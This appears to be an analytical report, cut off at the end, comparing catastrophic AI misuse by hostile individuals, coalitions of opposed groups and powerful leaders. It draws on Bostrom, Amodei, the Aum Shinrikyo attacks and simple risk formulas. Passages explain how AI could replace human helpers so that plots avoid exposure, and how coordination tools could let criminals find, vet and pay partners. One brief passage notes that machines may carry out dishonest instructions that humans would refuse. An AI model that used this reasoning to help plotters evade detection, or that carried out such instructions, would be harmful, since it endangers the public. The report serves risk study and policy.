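# Hostile Groups, Dominant Actors and Advanced AI: Who Could Use It for Catastrophe, and How the Risks Compare

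## Who the actors are, and why large crimes have needed many hands

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of AI systems to cause harm. This excludes accidents and cases where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists malicious use as one of four sources of catastrophe, along with reckless competition, organisational accidents and AI systems that escape human control.

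In the gravest form of misuse, a few people would use AI to pursue aims that almost everyone else opposes. Writers disagree about the source of the danger. Some expect destructive ability to spread until hostile individuals have it. Others worry that easier coordination will let groups that hate one another work together. Still others fear one actor with a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all rivals and keep them from recovering.

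*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from the AI developer Google DeepMind, limits misuse to cases where a user intends harm "against the intent of the developer". That excludes a developer's own chief executive who uses the company's system to harm the public. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to individuals or groups, which includes such an executive. Any comparison of small groups with powerful leaders requires this broader definition.

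### Antagonistic values and the people who hold them

Antagonistic values are aims whose fulfilment most other people would count as a serious harm. Two people who want different tax rates have different aims but not antagonistic ones, because either could live with the other's success. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did hold antagonistic values. On 20 March 1995, five men released a poison on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the cult wanted to bring about the end of the world.

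In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Their reasons might be hatred, revenge, delusion or just a wish to see what would happen. They are the extreme case of actors with antagonistic values, a group that also includes would-be tyrants, who want civilization to survive under their rule.

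In this report, a hostile small group is one person or a few people with antagonistic values who control neither a state nor a leading AI developer. A person acting alone has no accomplices who might betray him, but he has to do all the work himself. A small organised group, such as a terrorist cell, can divide the work but has to trust its members.

Several groups may also act at once. Opposed groups are hostile to one another, or to the same third party, but might still gain from a joint project. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, observe that armed groups without a common ideology already make limited exchanges when both sides benefit, a practice called transactional cooperation.

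Leaders of states and of AI developers start from a different position. They have staff, money and lawful authority before they plan anything. A developer's leaders may also have better AI than anyone outside the company. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the developer Anthropic in 2026 and found that the models which most sped up its research were ones it had not released, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

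Leaders can also have more ordinary motives. Bostrom separately considers the case in which powerful actors cause devastation because they have an incentive to, for example when each side in a crisis fears that the other will strike first. Almost anyone in their position might be tempted, even without the unusual values it takes to blow up a city for its own sake.

These types of actors sometimes overlap. States arm and train proxy groups, so a small group may draw on a government's resources without controlling one.

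### Destroying the world and ruling it

Mass destruction and the seizure of power are both catastrophic goals, but they need to be measured differently. For destruction, Bostrom proposes a threshold of "civilizational devastation", which he defines as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population of just over eight billion is about 1.2 billion people, compared with the 13 killed in the Tokyo attack.

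Bostrom wanted his threshold to mark harm bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures such as mass surveillance. He set it below human extinction because he thought harm well short of that would be enough.

A seizure of power might never cross that threshold, because a successful coup could kill few people and leave the economy running. Its reach and permanence make it catastrophic. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* therefore puts it in a separate category, in which a bad value system gains absolute control over most or all of humanity and a stable social order then prevents any better future.

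The goals also differ in what they require. An actor who wants destruction needs to succeed only once and can let everything fall apart afterwards, while one who wants to rule needs other people to keep obeying, perhaps for decades.

### How likelihood and severity combine

For attacks, Kempkey and colleagues use a standard formula from risk assessment:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

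The attempt rate is how often anyone tries a catastrophic attack, the success rate is the probability that an attempt works, and severity is the amount of harm if it does. In an invented example, crude attacks occur 100 times a year, half succeed and each success kills ten people, so the expected toll is 500 deaths a year. Someone also attempts a civilization-scale attack once a decade, with a 1 per cent chance of success and a billion deaths if it works. The expected toll of that attack is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000,000, or a million deaths a year. Even if this second estimate were a thousand times too high, the rare attack would still have the higher expected toll, at 1,000 deaths a year.

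Because the terms multiply, a very low value for any one of them keeps the product small. But the terms are not independent. More severe attacks are usually more complicated, and complicated projects have needed more people, which affects both how many plotters try and how many succeed.

### Refusal, leaks and failure

Every helper in a large project can refuse to take part, can expose it, or can do the job badly.

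One officer's refusal has helped prevent the use of a nuclear weapon. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine had both agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. The flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard and persuaded the captain to wait for orders from Moscow, according to Hendrycks and colleagues.

Exposure by someone they rely on is the more familiar danger for criminals. Kempkey and colleagues describe Grégoire Moutaux, a French far-right extremist who planned 15 attacks and offered a Ukrainian serviceman €16,000 for rifles and explosives. The serviceman told Ukraine's security service, which let the sale go ahead under its control and arrested Moutaux at the Polish border in May 2016.

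If each helper independently has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the plan before it is complete, the probability that a plan with n helpers stays secret is 0.98^n, which falls as n grows.

| Helpers | Chance that the plan stays secret |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 90% |
| 50 | about 36% |
| 100 | about 13% |
| 500 | about 0.004% |

The 2 per cent figure is invented, and the model omits factors that could raise or lower the chance of exposure. People who decline to join still know about the plan, so if half of those approached say no, a plot with 50 willing helpers has 100 people who could talk. But a helper who sees only a harmless-looking part of the job cannot reveal the rest. Real helpers are also not independent of one another. Members of a close-knit cult may all stay loyal, and one arrest may expose everyone.

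What might the true figure be? David Robert Grimes, a physicist, tried to estimate it from conspiracies that insiders had exposed. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that one leak is enough to end a conspiracy, and gives the chance of exposure within t years as

L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

where N is the number of people who know and p is each person's chance of leaking in a given year. The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a year, which the model then treats as a steady rate of exposure. In a *Correction* (2016) Grimes amended the formula for conspiracies whose membership changes over time, but the version above still holds for a constant N.

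His cases were the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from infected men, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The lowest estimate of p was about 4 in a million. At that rate, a conspiracy of 2,531 people could last five years, or one of 1,257 people ten years, before its chance of exposure passed 5 per cent. The FBI case gave a p about 60 times higher, which lowers the five-year limit to about 42 people.

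These numbers do not support the 2 per cent in the table. For 50 people over five years, Grimes's formula gives a chance of exposure of about 0.1 per cent on his lowest estimate and 6 per cent on his highest. But he chose his inputs to favour the conspirators, counting whole agencies as though every employee knew the secret. He also left out discovery by outsiders, and his subjects were staff of official bodies whom nobody was hunting, whereas people planning violence have to evade the police.

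An estimate for terrorist cells gives plotters much worse odds. Risk Management Solutions, a firm that models disasters for insurers, calculated that the authorities are twice as likely to foil a cell of three as a lone terrorist, and 95 per cent likely to foil a cell of ten, ProgramBusiness reported. A risk of about 26 per cent per member roughly reproduces those figures. But they come from a commercial model, and the record of actual plots suggests the opposite.

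Two studies suggest that helpers bring ability to a plot as well as risk. *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016), from START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland, draws on 504 terrorist plots in the United States between 1980 and 2015. Half of the plots by one person succeeded at least partly, compared with 61 per cent of those with two or three participants and 73 per cent of those with four or more. *An Analysis of Terrorist Attack Perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon and colleagues, 2024) found a similar but weaker pattern among more than 140 people convicted of extremist offences. In that study, 30 per cent of lone attackers completed their plans, compared with 40 per cent of pairs and 41 per cent of group members.

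This probably doesn't refute the argument from many hands, because the same American data show that more complicated plots fail more often. Of plots with no more than two known preparatory acts, 68 per cent succeeded, compared with 23.5 per cent of those with more than ten. START suggests that sharing these acts among several people makes each person less conspicuous, though it admits that this explanation is largely conjecture. It would fit both findings, since extra people could help with a job of a given size while bigger jobs still failed more often. None of the data covers anything near Bostrom's threshold, and a category of "four or more" is little guide to a project that needs fifty people.

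*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) examined 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets and concluded that conventional police work and domestic intelligence collection had stopped most of them by revealing what the plotters were doing. It found that clever analysis of scattered clues had played a smaller part. A project with more purchases, meetings and messages gives investigators more to find.

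Rulers may give their orders openly, so secrecy matters less to them, but they still need people to carry the orders out. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, points out that even dictators rely on others, including soldiers and civil servants.

### What AI changes about helpers

AI matters here because it may do work that once required a person. Kempkey and colleagues note that a human mentor can adapt advice to a plotter's situation, but that every conversation with one risks exposure. An AI system can also adapt its advice, without bringing another person into the plot. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a research review, cites experiments in which delegating to machines made dishonesty easier, since a machine may carry out instructions that a human proxy might reject. On the invented figures above, replacing 45 of 50 helpers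 with AI would raise the chance of keeping the secret from 36 to 90 per cent.

How far that is possible depends on which AI the plotter can get. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Its maker usually runs it on computers the maker controls and can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, so a plotter who uses one has not fully escaped witnesses. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its maker has released its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. The maker cannot supervise or withdraw a copy once someone has downloaded it.

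An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimated that by October 2026 its agents were completing, without human intervention, 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. It put the share at 35 per cent for tasks that take four to eight hours. Progress is slower where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the results useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents still need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes, and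 a plotter who relied on them would have to be able to spot those mistakes.

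## The case that destructive ability will reach hostile individuals and small groups

Someone plotting alone usually lacks expertise as well as help, and AI might supply both. But the fear that technology will put mass destruction within reach of ordinary people is older than today's AI. Bill Joy expressed it early on, when he was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" in the twenty-first century. He thought that anyone with the knowledge could use genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), because they would need neither rare materials nor large facilities. He contrasted this with the twentieth century, when building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes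 tended to be large operations.

Self-replication makes the danger worse because an engineered organism, unlike a bomb, can copy itself, so the damage may be far out of proportion to the attacker's resources. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy wrote. Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, killed three people with bombs over 17 years and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist.

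### The easy bomb

Joy warned about three fields. Bostrom generalizes the argument by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

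Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough.

To persuade other physicists to keep the discovery secret, Szilard would have had to tell them about it. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but the students it expelled would have tried to work out why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Confiscating the world's glass and batteries would have been hopeless. Bostrom thinks that extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would eventually have destroyed many cities.

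Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. The world has no dependable way to solve global problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake. Human motives vary so widely that some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

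An attack that does more damage can threaten civilization even if it is harder to carry out. If five semi-skilled people could build one small, bulky nuclear device in a year, terrorism would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a biological agent that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years. Catastrophe could therefore come from very many people each doing a moderate amount of harm, or from one group doing an extreme amount.

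In either case, his argument relies on large numbers of people having access. Any randomly chosen person has a small chance of wanting to use such a weapon, so among enough people, somebody will. He adds that the first attack would make the idea familiar to everyone else.

### Skill and the wish to kill

Bostrom's argument depends on how many people have the ability, while a more recent version by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, depends on which people have it. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei thinks that people who are more able to commit mass murder may be less likely to want to.

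Amodei reasons that someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined character and a lot to lose. Few such people want to kill millions of strangers. A disturbed loner may want to, but can carry out a school shooting at most. Amodei fears that AI will give the specialist's ability to loners who lack the specialist's reasons for restraint. He imagines something like technical support, with a system guiding a person of average ability through a process that takes weeks or months and helping when something goes wrong.

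Amodei acknowledges that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which may suggest that ability and malice are not negatively correlated. He answers that the evidence is selective. If only skilled people can carry out a difficult attack, everyone who succeeds will be skilled, however rare malice is among skilled people. This reasoning is sound, but it also means that a list of successful attackers cannot show whether the negative correlation exists. A crime that needs little skill would be a better test, and Amodei points to school shootings, which people of low ability do commit.

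### The arithmetic of large numbers

Suppose that N people are able to carry out a mass attack and that each of them independently has a probability q of doing so successfully in a given year. The chance that none of them does is (1 − q)^N, so the chance of at least one successful attack is

1 − (1 − q)^N

The table sets q at one in ten million, an invented figure.

| People able to attack | Chance of at least one success in a year | Chance over ten years |
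|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The risk in this table rises only because more people are able to act, not because anyone becomes more violent. Wider access may therefore matter more than any improvement in the abilities of existing experts. Amodei says Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Doubling q for the original 10,000 people raises the yearly risk from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, whereas a hundredfold increase in their number raises it to 9.5 per cent.

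The result depends on the assumption that newly able people are as likely to attack successfully as those who were already able. When the number of able people rises from 10,000 to a million, the total annual risk hardly changes, at about 0.2 per cent, if each of the 990,000 newcomers has only a one-in-a-billion chance per year of attacking successfully, but it reaches 63 per cent if that chance is one in a million.

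Amodei's account of motive points towards the higher figure, because he thinks the newcomers include the people whom a lack of skill was holding back. But q also depends on whether someone who wants mass death chooses this way of causing it, persists and succeeds, and the newcomers could be worse than the experts at persisting and succeeding.

The formula also counts an attack of any size as a success. One success is enough for catastrophe on Bostrom's second route, but his first route takes hundreds. If q is one in ten million and 100 million people could attack, the expected number of successes is ten a year. It would reach 800 a year only if everyone on Earth could attack.

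### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, combined the wish for mass death with the means to pursue it more fully than any other group has. Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara, started it as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could help avert, then one that only they would survive, and finally one that they ought to hasten. The last change seems to have followed Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. By then its members had already murdered a disillusioned follower, a lawyer, and the lawyer's wife and one-year-old son.

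*Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a report by the staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cited Japanese government estimates that put the cult's assets at about $1 billion. The cult required followers who wanted to advance to hand over everything they owned, and it sold Asahara's bathwater at $20 for a small bottle. Most of the officials and experts the staff interviewed put its worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000.

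It also had scientists. Its "ministry" of science and technology reportedly had more than 300 members, under a physicist from Osaka University. The chief chemist is said to have joined because the cult had better research facilities than his university. Seiichi Endo, who had studied virology, ran the research on chemical and biological weapons. (Amodei mistakenly calls him the cult's leader.)

Despite all this money and training, the cult never carried out a successful biological attack. A glossary published with Bleek's report counts six failed attempts between 1990 and 1995. No one appears to have fallen ill, not even cult members who accidentally exposed themselves. Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from Danzig, Sageman and colleagues' *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), a study based on interviews with insiders. When Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, presented the first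 edition, he explained the contrast with chemical weapons by saying that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, while a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reported his remarks.

Even the chemical attacks were erratic. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, lists three that used the nerve agent sarin. In March 1994 the cult tried to kill the leader of a rival sect, but its equipment malfunctioned and contaminated the operators. In June the cult killed seven people in the town of Matsumoto. The subway attack followed in March 1995, after sympathisers in Japan's armed forces warned the cult of a coming police raid. Zanders puts the number of injured at more than 5,500, though the glossary with Bleek's report gives 1,039.

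Aum Shinrikyo shows that the motive exists and can take hold among educated people with careers to lose, which counts somewhat against Amodei's negative correlation. It also casts doubt on the formula's assumption of independence. About a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the crimes, while ordinary followers seem to have helped mostly without knowing it. One leader's change of belief gave a physicist, a chemist and a doctor the same motive at the same time. If motives cluster like this, the same average q produces fewer years with an attack, but the attackers are more likely to have colleagues and money.

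### How rare is the motive?

Individuals with similar aims have appeared from time to time. Amodei writes that Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher, "seems to have orchestrated" the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and sickened 17. If Ivins was responsible, he is an example of the dangerous specialist Amodei considers rare. The Norwegian terrorist Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in 2011, had the motive but lacked the skill. He recommended anthrax in his manifesto, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained it or could produce it.

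A few cases like these are not enough to estimate q. Bleek, writing in about 2011, knew of only two attempts by non-state actors to make biological weapons and spread them through the air: Aum Shinrikyo's and the 2001 letters. That suggests such attempts are very rare, but nobody knows how many people could have made one and chose not to. Bostrom assumes that the apocalyptic residual exists and does not try to measure it.

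The value of q could be dangerously high even after a long period without a catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100,000 people had been able to carry out a catastrophic biological attack throughout the past 20 years and that none had done so. That is two million person-years without a success. If q were 1.5 in a million, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of such a record. With a million people able to attack, the same q would give a 78 per cent chance of at least one success in any one year. The record is also consistent with a q of zero, so it is compatible with both Amodei's fears and the view that almost nobody would ever carry out such an attack.

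### Is the danger growing?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking or financial crashes. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. Sandberg looked at an index of weapon lethality, which rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

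Joy wrote in 2000 that abuses of genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology were already widely within the reach of individuals. A quarter of a century later, no individual has used these technologies to commit mass murder on anything like the scale he feared, which is a serious problem for his argument. It is less of a problem for Bostrom, because in his imagined history the damage done by small groups would not have increased until somebody discovered the easy bomb.

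The physicist Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that no ordinary test can settle the hypothesis, because it covers all possible future technologies. He offers a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or global governance. He suspects that people choose between the two according to whether they believe in "recipes for ruin", his term for cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe.

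Such a recipe could be very well hidden. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would hardly ever see fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most flames. They would need to learn a good deal of chemistry before realising that magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide and that one small fire might spread across the sands. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows why a civilization might be able to infer little about its future safety from its past.

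He also argues that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on its surroundings as well as on the laws of physics, which weakens Bostrom's image of the urn. A germ that devastates one population may do nothing to another that is immune, and fire is less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade. In the formula, defences lower q even if N keeps growing.

Nielsen still leans towards Bostrom's view. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* (2024), he writes that under present institutions people will probably find recipes for ruin one day, and that AI far more capable than humans would greatly speed this up. He offers this as an opinion and attributes it partly to training, because physicists and chemists learn how much potential lies hidden in matter and economists mostly do not. That difference may explain why he and Hanson disagree, but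 it isn't evidence for either view.

Hanson also suspects that extreme, unlikely scenarios lead to bad policy, much as lawyers say that hard cases make bad law. In his view, anyone who uses such scenarios to argue for the intensive surveillance and global governance that Bostrom proposes should also consider the extreme, unlikely scenarios in which those remedies go wrong.

### Would they choose such weapons?

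Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that violent people may have no interest in a weapon that is available to them. Germs might infect the attacker, are hard to aim at particular victims, and do not suit the military-style fantasies of many killers. Most disturbed people might also lack the patience for months of careful work, even with an AI system guiding every step.

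He adds that murderers copy one another. Serial killing was common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, though he knows of no technological change that would explain the shift. On this view, an attack can be possible for years without anybody attempting it, in which case q in the formula stays close to zero while N rises.

Amodei still calls this "very flimsy protection". Attackers' preferences can change without warning. Ideological terrorists can put a great deal of time and effort into a plan, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did. As biology advances, attackers may also become able to target people of a particular ancestry, which would give some of them a new reason to choose biological weapons. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as the means become widely available, but he sees a serious risk of one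 over several years, because the chances add up across millions of people.

Aum Shinrikyo's history gives some support to both sides. The cult kept trying for years despite repeated failures, so a group, at least, can have both patience and a wish for mass death. But it also moved towards the weapons that worked. According to Bleek, Asahara even decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. If AI made biological weapons more reliable, such a group would have less reason to give up on them. The evidence that a lone attacker can be that persistent is thinner, and rests mainly on Kaczynski and perhaps Ivins.

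Finally, Amodei argues that even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once". That is true of a weapon that could kill millions after a single release. If each attack could destroy only one city, a handful of unusual killers would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold, and reaching it would depend largely on whether others copied them.

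## The case that cheap coordination lets opposed groups combine

A group too weak to cause a catastrophe alone might manage it with a partner, even one it hates. On one view, such alliances are rare mainly because they are expensive and dangerous to arrange, and AI could greatly reduce this coordination cost. The coordination cost covers finding and checking partners, agreeing and enforcing terms, and avoiding exposure.

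The reasoning goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that transaction costs, the costs of using a market, strongly affect how people organise business. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues count learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance among these costs, and think AI agents could do all of this very cheaply. They expect agents to save effort on ordinary deals and to lead people to attempt projects that would otherwise not have seemed worth the trouble. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" the costs of finding, negotiating and enforcing.

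Coase also argued that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were easy. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* describes a polluter who pays a neighbour to put up with some smoke, which can leave both better off than a total ban or no limits at all. Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, hopes that AI agents will strike millions of such bargains on people's behalf.

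Tools that help neighbours reach agreement could also help conspirators. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* presents designs for several such tools and warns that confidential ones could enable crime rings and coup plots. Forethought, a research organisation focused on the transition to advanced AI, published the designs hoping to encourage safer versions of the tools.

### How AI could lower each cost

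A group planning violence cannot easily advertise for a partner, but an AI agent could search on its behalf. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent can assess thousands of possible counterparties at once. Forethought imagines AI helpers that keep a private profile of what each user wants and can offer, look for matches, and disclose only enough to show whether contact is worthwhile. Forethought thinks current systems could already support this, but it sees a dilemma over privacy because open profiles invite surveillance and fully private ones let criminals collude. Kempkey and colleagues add that AI might notice opportunities people miss, such as two groups' plans that would be more effective if synchronised.

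Once a group has found a candidate, it has to check that the stranger is neither a fraud nor a police officer. In another of Forethought's designs, two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor. One gives the auditor its confidential records, and the auditor answers only the questions agreed in advance, then deletes the records. A group could in principle use this to prove that it had money or a particular skill without naming its members. Forethought considers this technically difficult because the useful versions would have to be extremely reliable. The auditor would also need to recognise faked records, which an undercover police unit would prepare.

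Bargaining is easier to automate. Each side could tell an AI delegate what it wants, and the delegates could negotiate through a neutral mediator that is given both sides' private positions and looks for terms both would accept. Shahidi and colleagues report that AI agents already negotiate, though imperfectly. As Forethought notes, impossibility theorems show that even with a perfect mediator, parties will sometimes do better by misstating their position, unless the mediator gives up many deals that would have benefited everyone.

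Krier offers a partial remedy for this, using the example of homeowners selling to a developer. Each owner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software combines the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. An owner who exaggerates may prevent the sale and gains nothing, because everyone receives the same price.

Criminals have a harder time enforcing agreements than businesses do, since no court will uphold an agreement to commit murder. Krier suggests reputation systems and automated escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the work is done. Forethought would have an AI arbitrator decide when to release the money. But the arbitrator has to know what happened, and Forethought says current systems cannot properly weigh conflicting digital evidence about events in the physical world. Escrow also does little about betrayal, since a refund doesn't help a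 plotter whose partner has gone to the police.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes the more ambitious claim that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could remove the need for mutual trust by making "iron-clad contracts" possible. Today's AI agents cannot provide such contracts.

Finally, the partners have to combine what each can contribute. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that AI could match groups with complementary abilities, which might then carry out an attack that neither could alone. AI could also handle some of the routine communication and planning between them, so fewer people on each side would need to meet.

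### A worked example

Suppose a destructive project costs 100. Group A would pay up to 70 to see it happen and group B up to 60, so neither will act alone. Together they value it at 130, and they will go ahead if

70 + 60 > 100 + coordination cost

If coordination costs 50, the total cost is 150, which is more than the project is worth to A and B combined, so they don't go ahead. If coordination costs 10, the total is only 110 and they can reach a deal. B will pay at most 60 and A at most 70, so A has to pay between 50 and 70. If A pays 60 and B pays 50, each comes out 10 ahead.

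They could still fail to agree. If A claims the project is worth only 50 to it and B claims 45, each hoping the other will pay more, their stated values total 95 and the project looks like a waste of money.

The table divides the coordination cost of 50 into invented parts and then lowers them in two steps.

| Part of the cost | Today | Search and bargaining become free | Checking and enforcement also halve |
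|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a partner | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking the partner and avoiding exposure | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Bargaining | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Enforcing terms | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Joining skills | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| Do they act? | No | No | Yes |

Even if search and bargaining were free, the total here would not fall below 30, as it has to. It is unknown whether real groups resemble this pair. But AI agents seem closest to doing search and bargaining well, while checking and enforcement depend on the designs that Forethought considers furthest from working. AI could therefore lower coordination costs a good deal without producing many new alliances between people who cannot trust one another.

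### Why opposed groups need an aim in common

Now suppose the project would also do 40 worth of damage to B, perhaps by killing some of B's supporters or by making A much stronger. The project is then worth only 20 to B, and 90 to the two groups together. No deal is possible even at zero coordination cost, because A cannot compensate B.

In the formula, harm to a partner has the same effect as a coordination cost, except that better communication does not reduce it. The project would go ahead with any harm to B below 30 if the coordination cost were zero, and below 20 if it were 10. Opposed groups therefore need a shared destructive aim that would do little damage to either of them. Two militias that both want a third country to collapse might have such an aim, but two that each want to rule the same capital do not.

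The test becomes harder to pass as the destruction grows. According to Kempkey and colleagues, terrorist groups with close ties to a local population tend to avoid indiscriminate violence, because they depend on those people for recruits, resources and legitimacy. An attack near Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity killed would probably kill many supporters of almost any group that took part. Few violent groups could accept such losses, so the coordination argument applies to more groups when the target is a single country or city than when it is civilization.

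Transactional cooperation, in which one group buys what it needs from another, requires less agreement than a joint project. Suppose A values a project at 70, but it would cost 100 without B's help. If B has a skill that cuts the cost to 50, including B's own expenses, it becomes worthwhile for A to hire B, and B need not care about the target. A seller who knew that the buyer was planning a catastrophe would still have to weigh its own likely losses, so a seller who does not know what the purchase is for is more dangerous.

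AI may also reduce the need for partners by making the project itself cheaper. If the cost fell from 100 to 65, A would go ahead alone. A skilled ally is also less valuable if an AI system can supply the missing skill, so the coordination argument matters most for what software cannot provide, such as money, materials and territory.

### The people who would lose

The example so far leaves out the victims. Suppose there are 200 of them and each would lose 1. Their total loss of 200 would exceed A and B's joint gain, which is at most 30. If organising costs each victim 1.5, or 300 in total, they do nothing. If AI cuts that to 0.1 each, or 20 in total, they could sensibly spend up to 180 on preventing the project.

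Krier emphasises this possibility. He imagines that when a factory's owners want to raise its emissions, the AI agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition and name a collective price. At present, people in the residents' position usually lose to a small, determined opponent because each has too little at stake to justify the effort of organising.

Buying off the plotters would be a poor use of the victims' money, since it would reward anyone else who prepared an attack. Krier accepts that bargaining is useless against somebody who intends to release a pathogen, and says the state has to forbid such acts and enforce the ban. He thinks the same AI tools could help the state do this better. In the example, the victims would spend their 180 on policing and defences instead.

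Easy coordination does not guarantee that the potential victims of a plot will combine to stop it. Each victim benefits from prevention whether or not he pays for it, so some will leave the paying to others unless the state taxes everyone. The victims also have to learn of the danger in time, while the plotters know their own plans from the start.

Forethought is also concerned that actors who face particular barriers to coordination today could gain the most from removing them. Law-abiding people already have courts and open markets, while militants have neither, so private arbitration and secret matchmaking might help militants more than their victims. But states have large police forces and would also find it easier to share information and search for plotters. Forethought expects speeding up some kinds of coordination technology to be beneficial on balance, but considers the overall balance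 of harms and benefits an open question.

### Trade and threats between people with opposed values

Some theoretical work covers bargains between people who want different things for moral reasons. Most of it concerns the distant future and assumes the parties have extremely capable AI, but the incentives it describes also apply to A and B.

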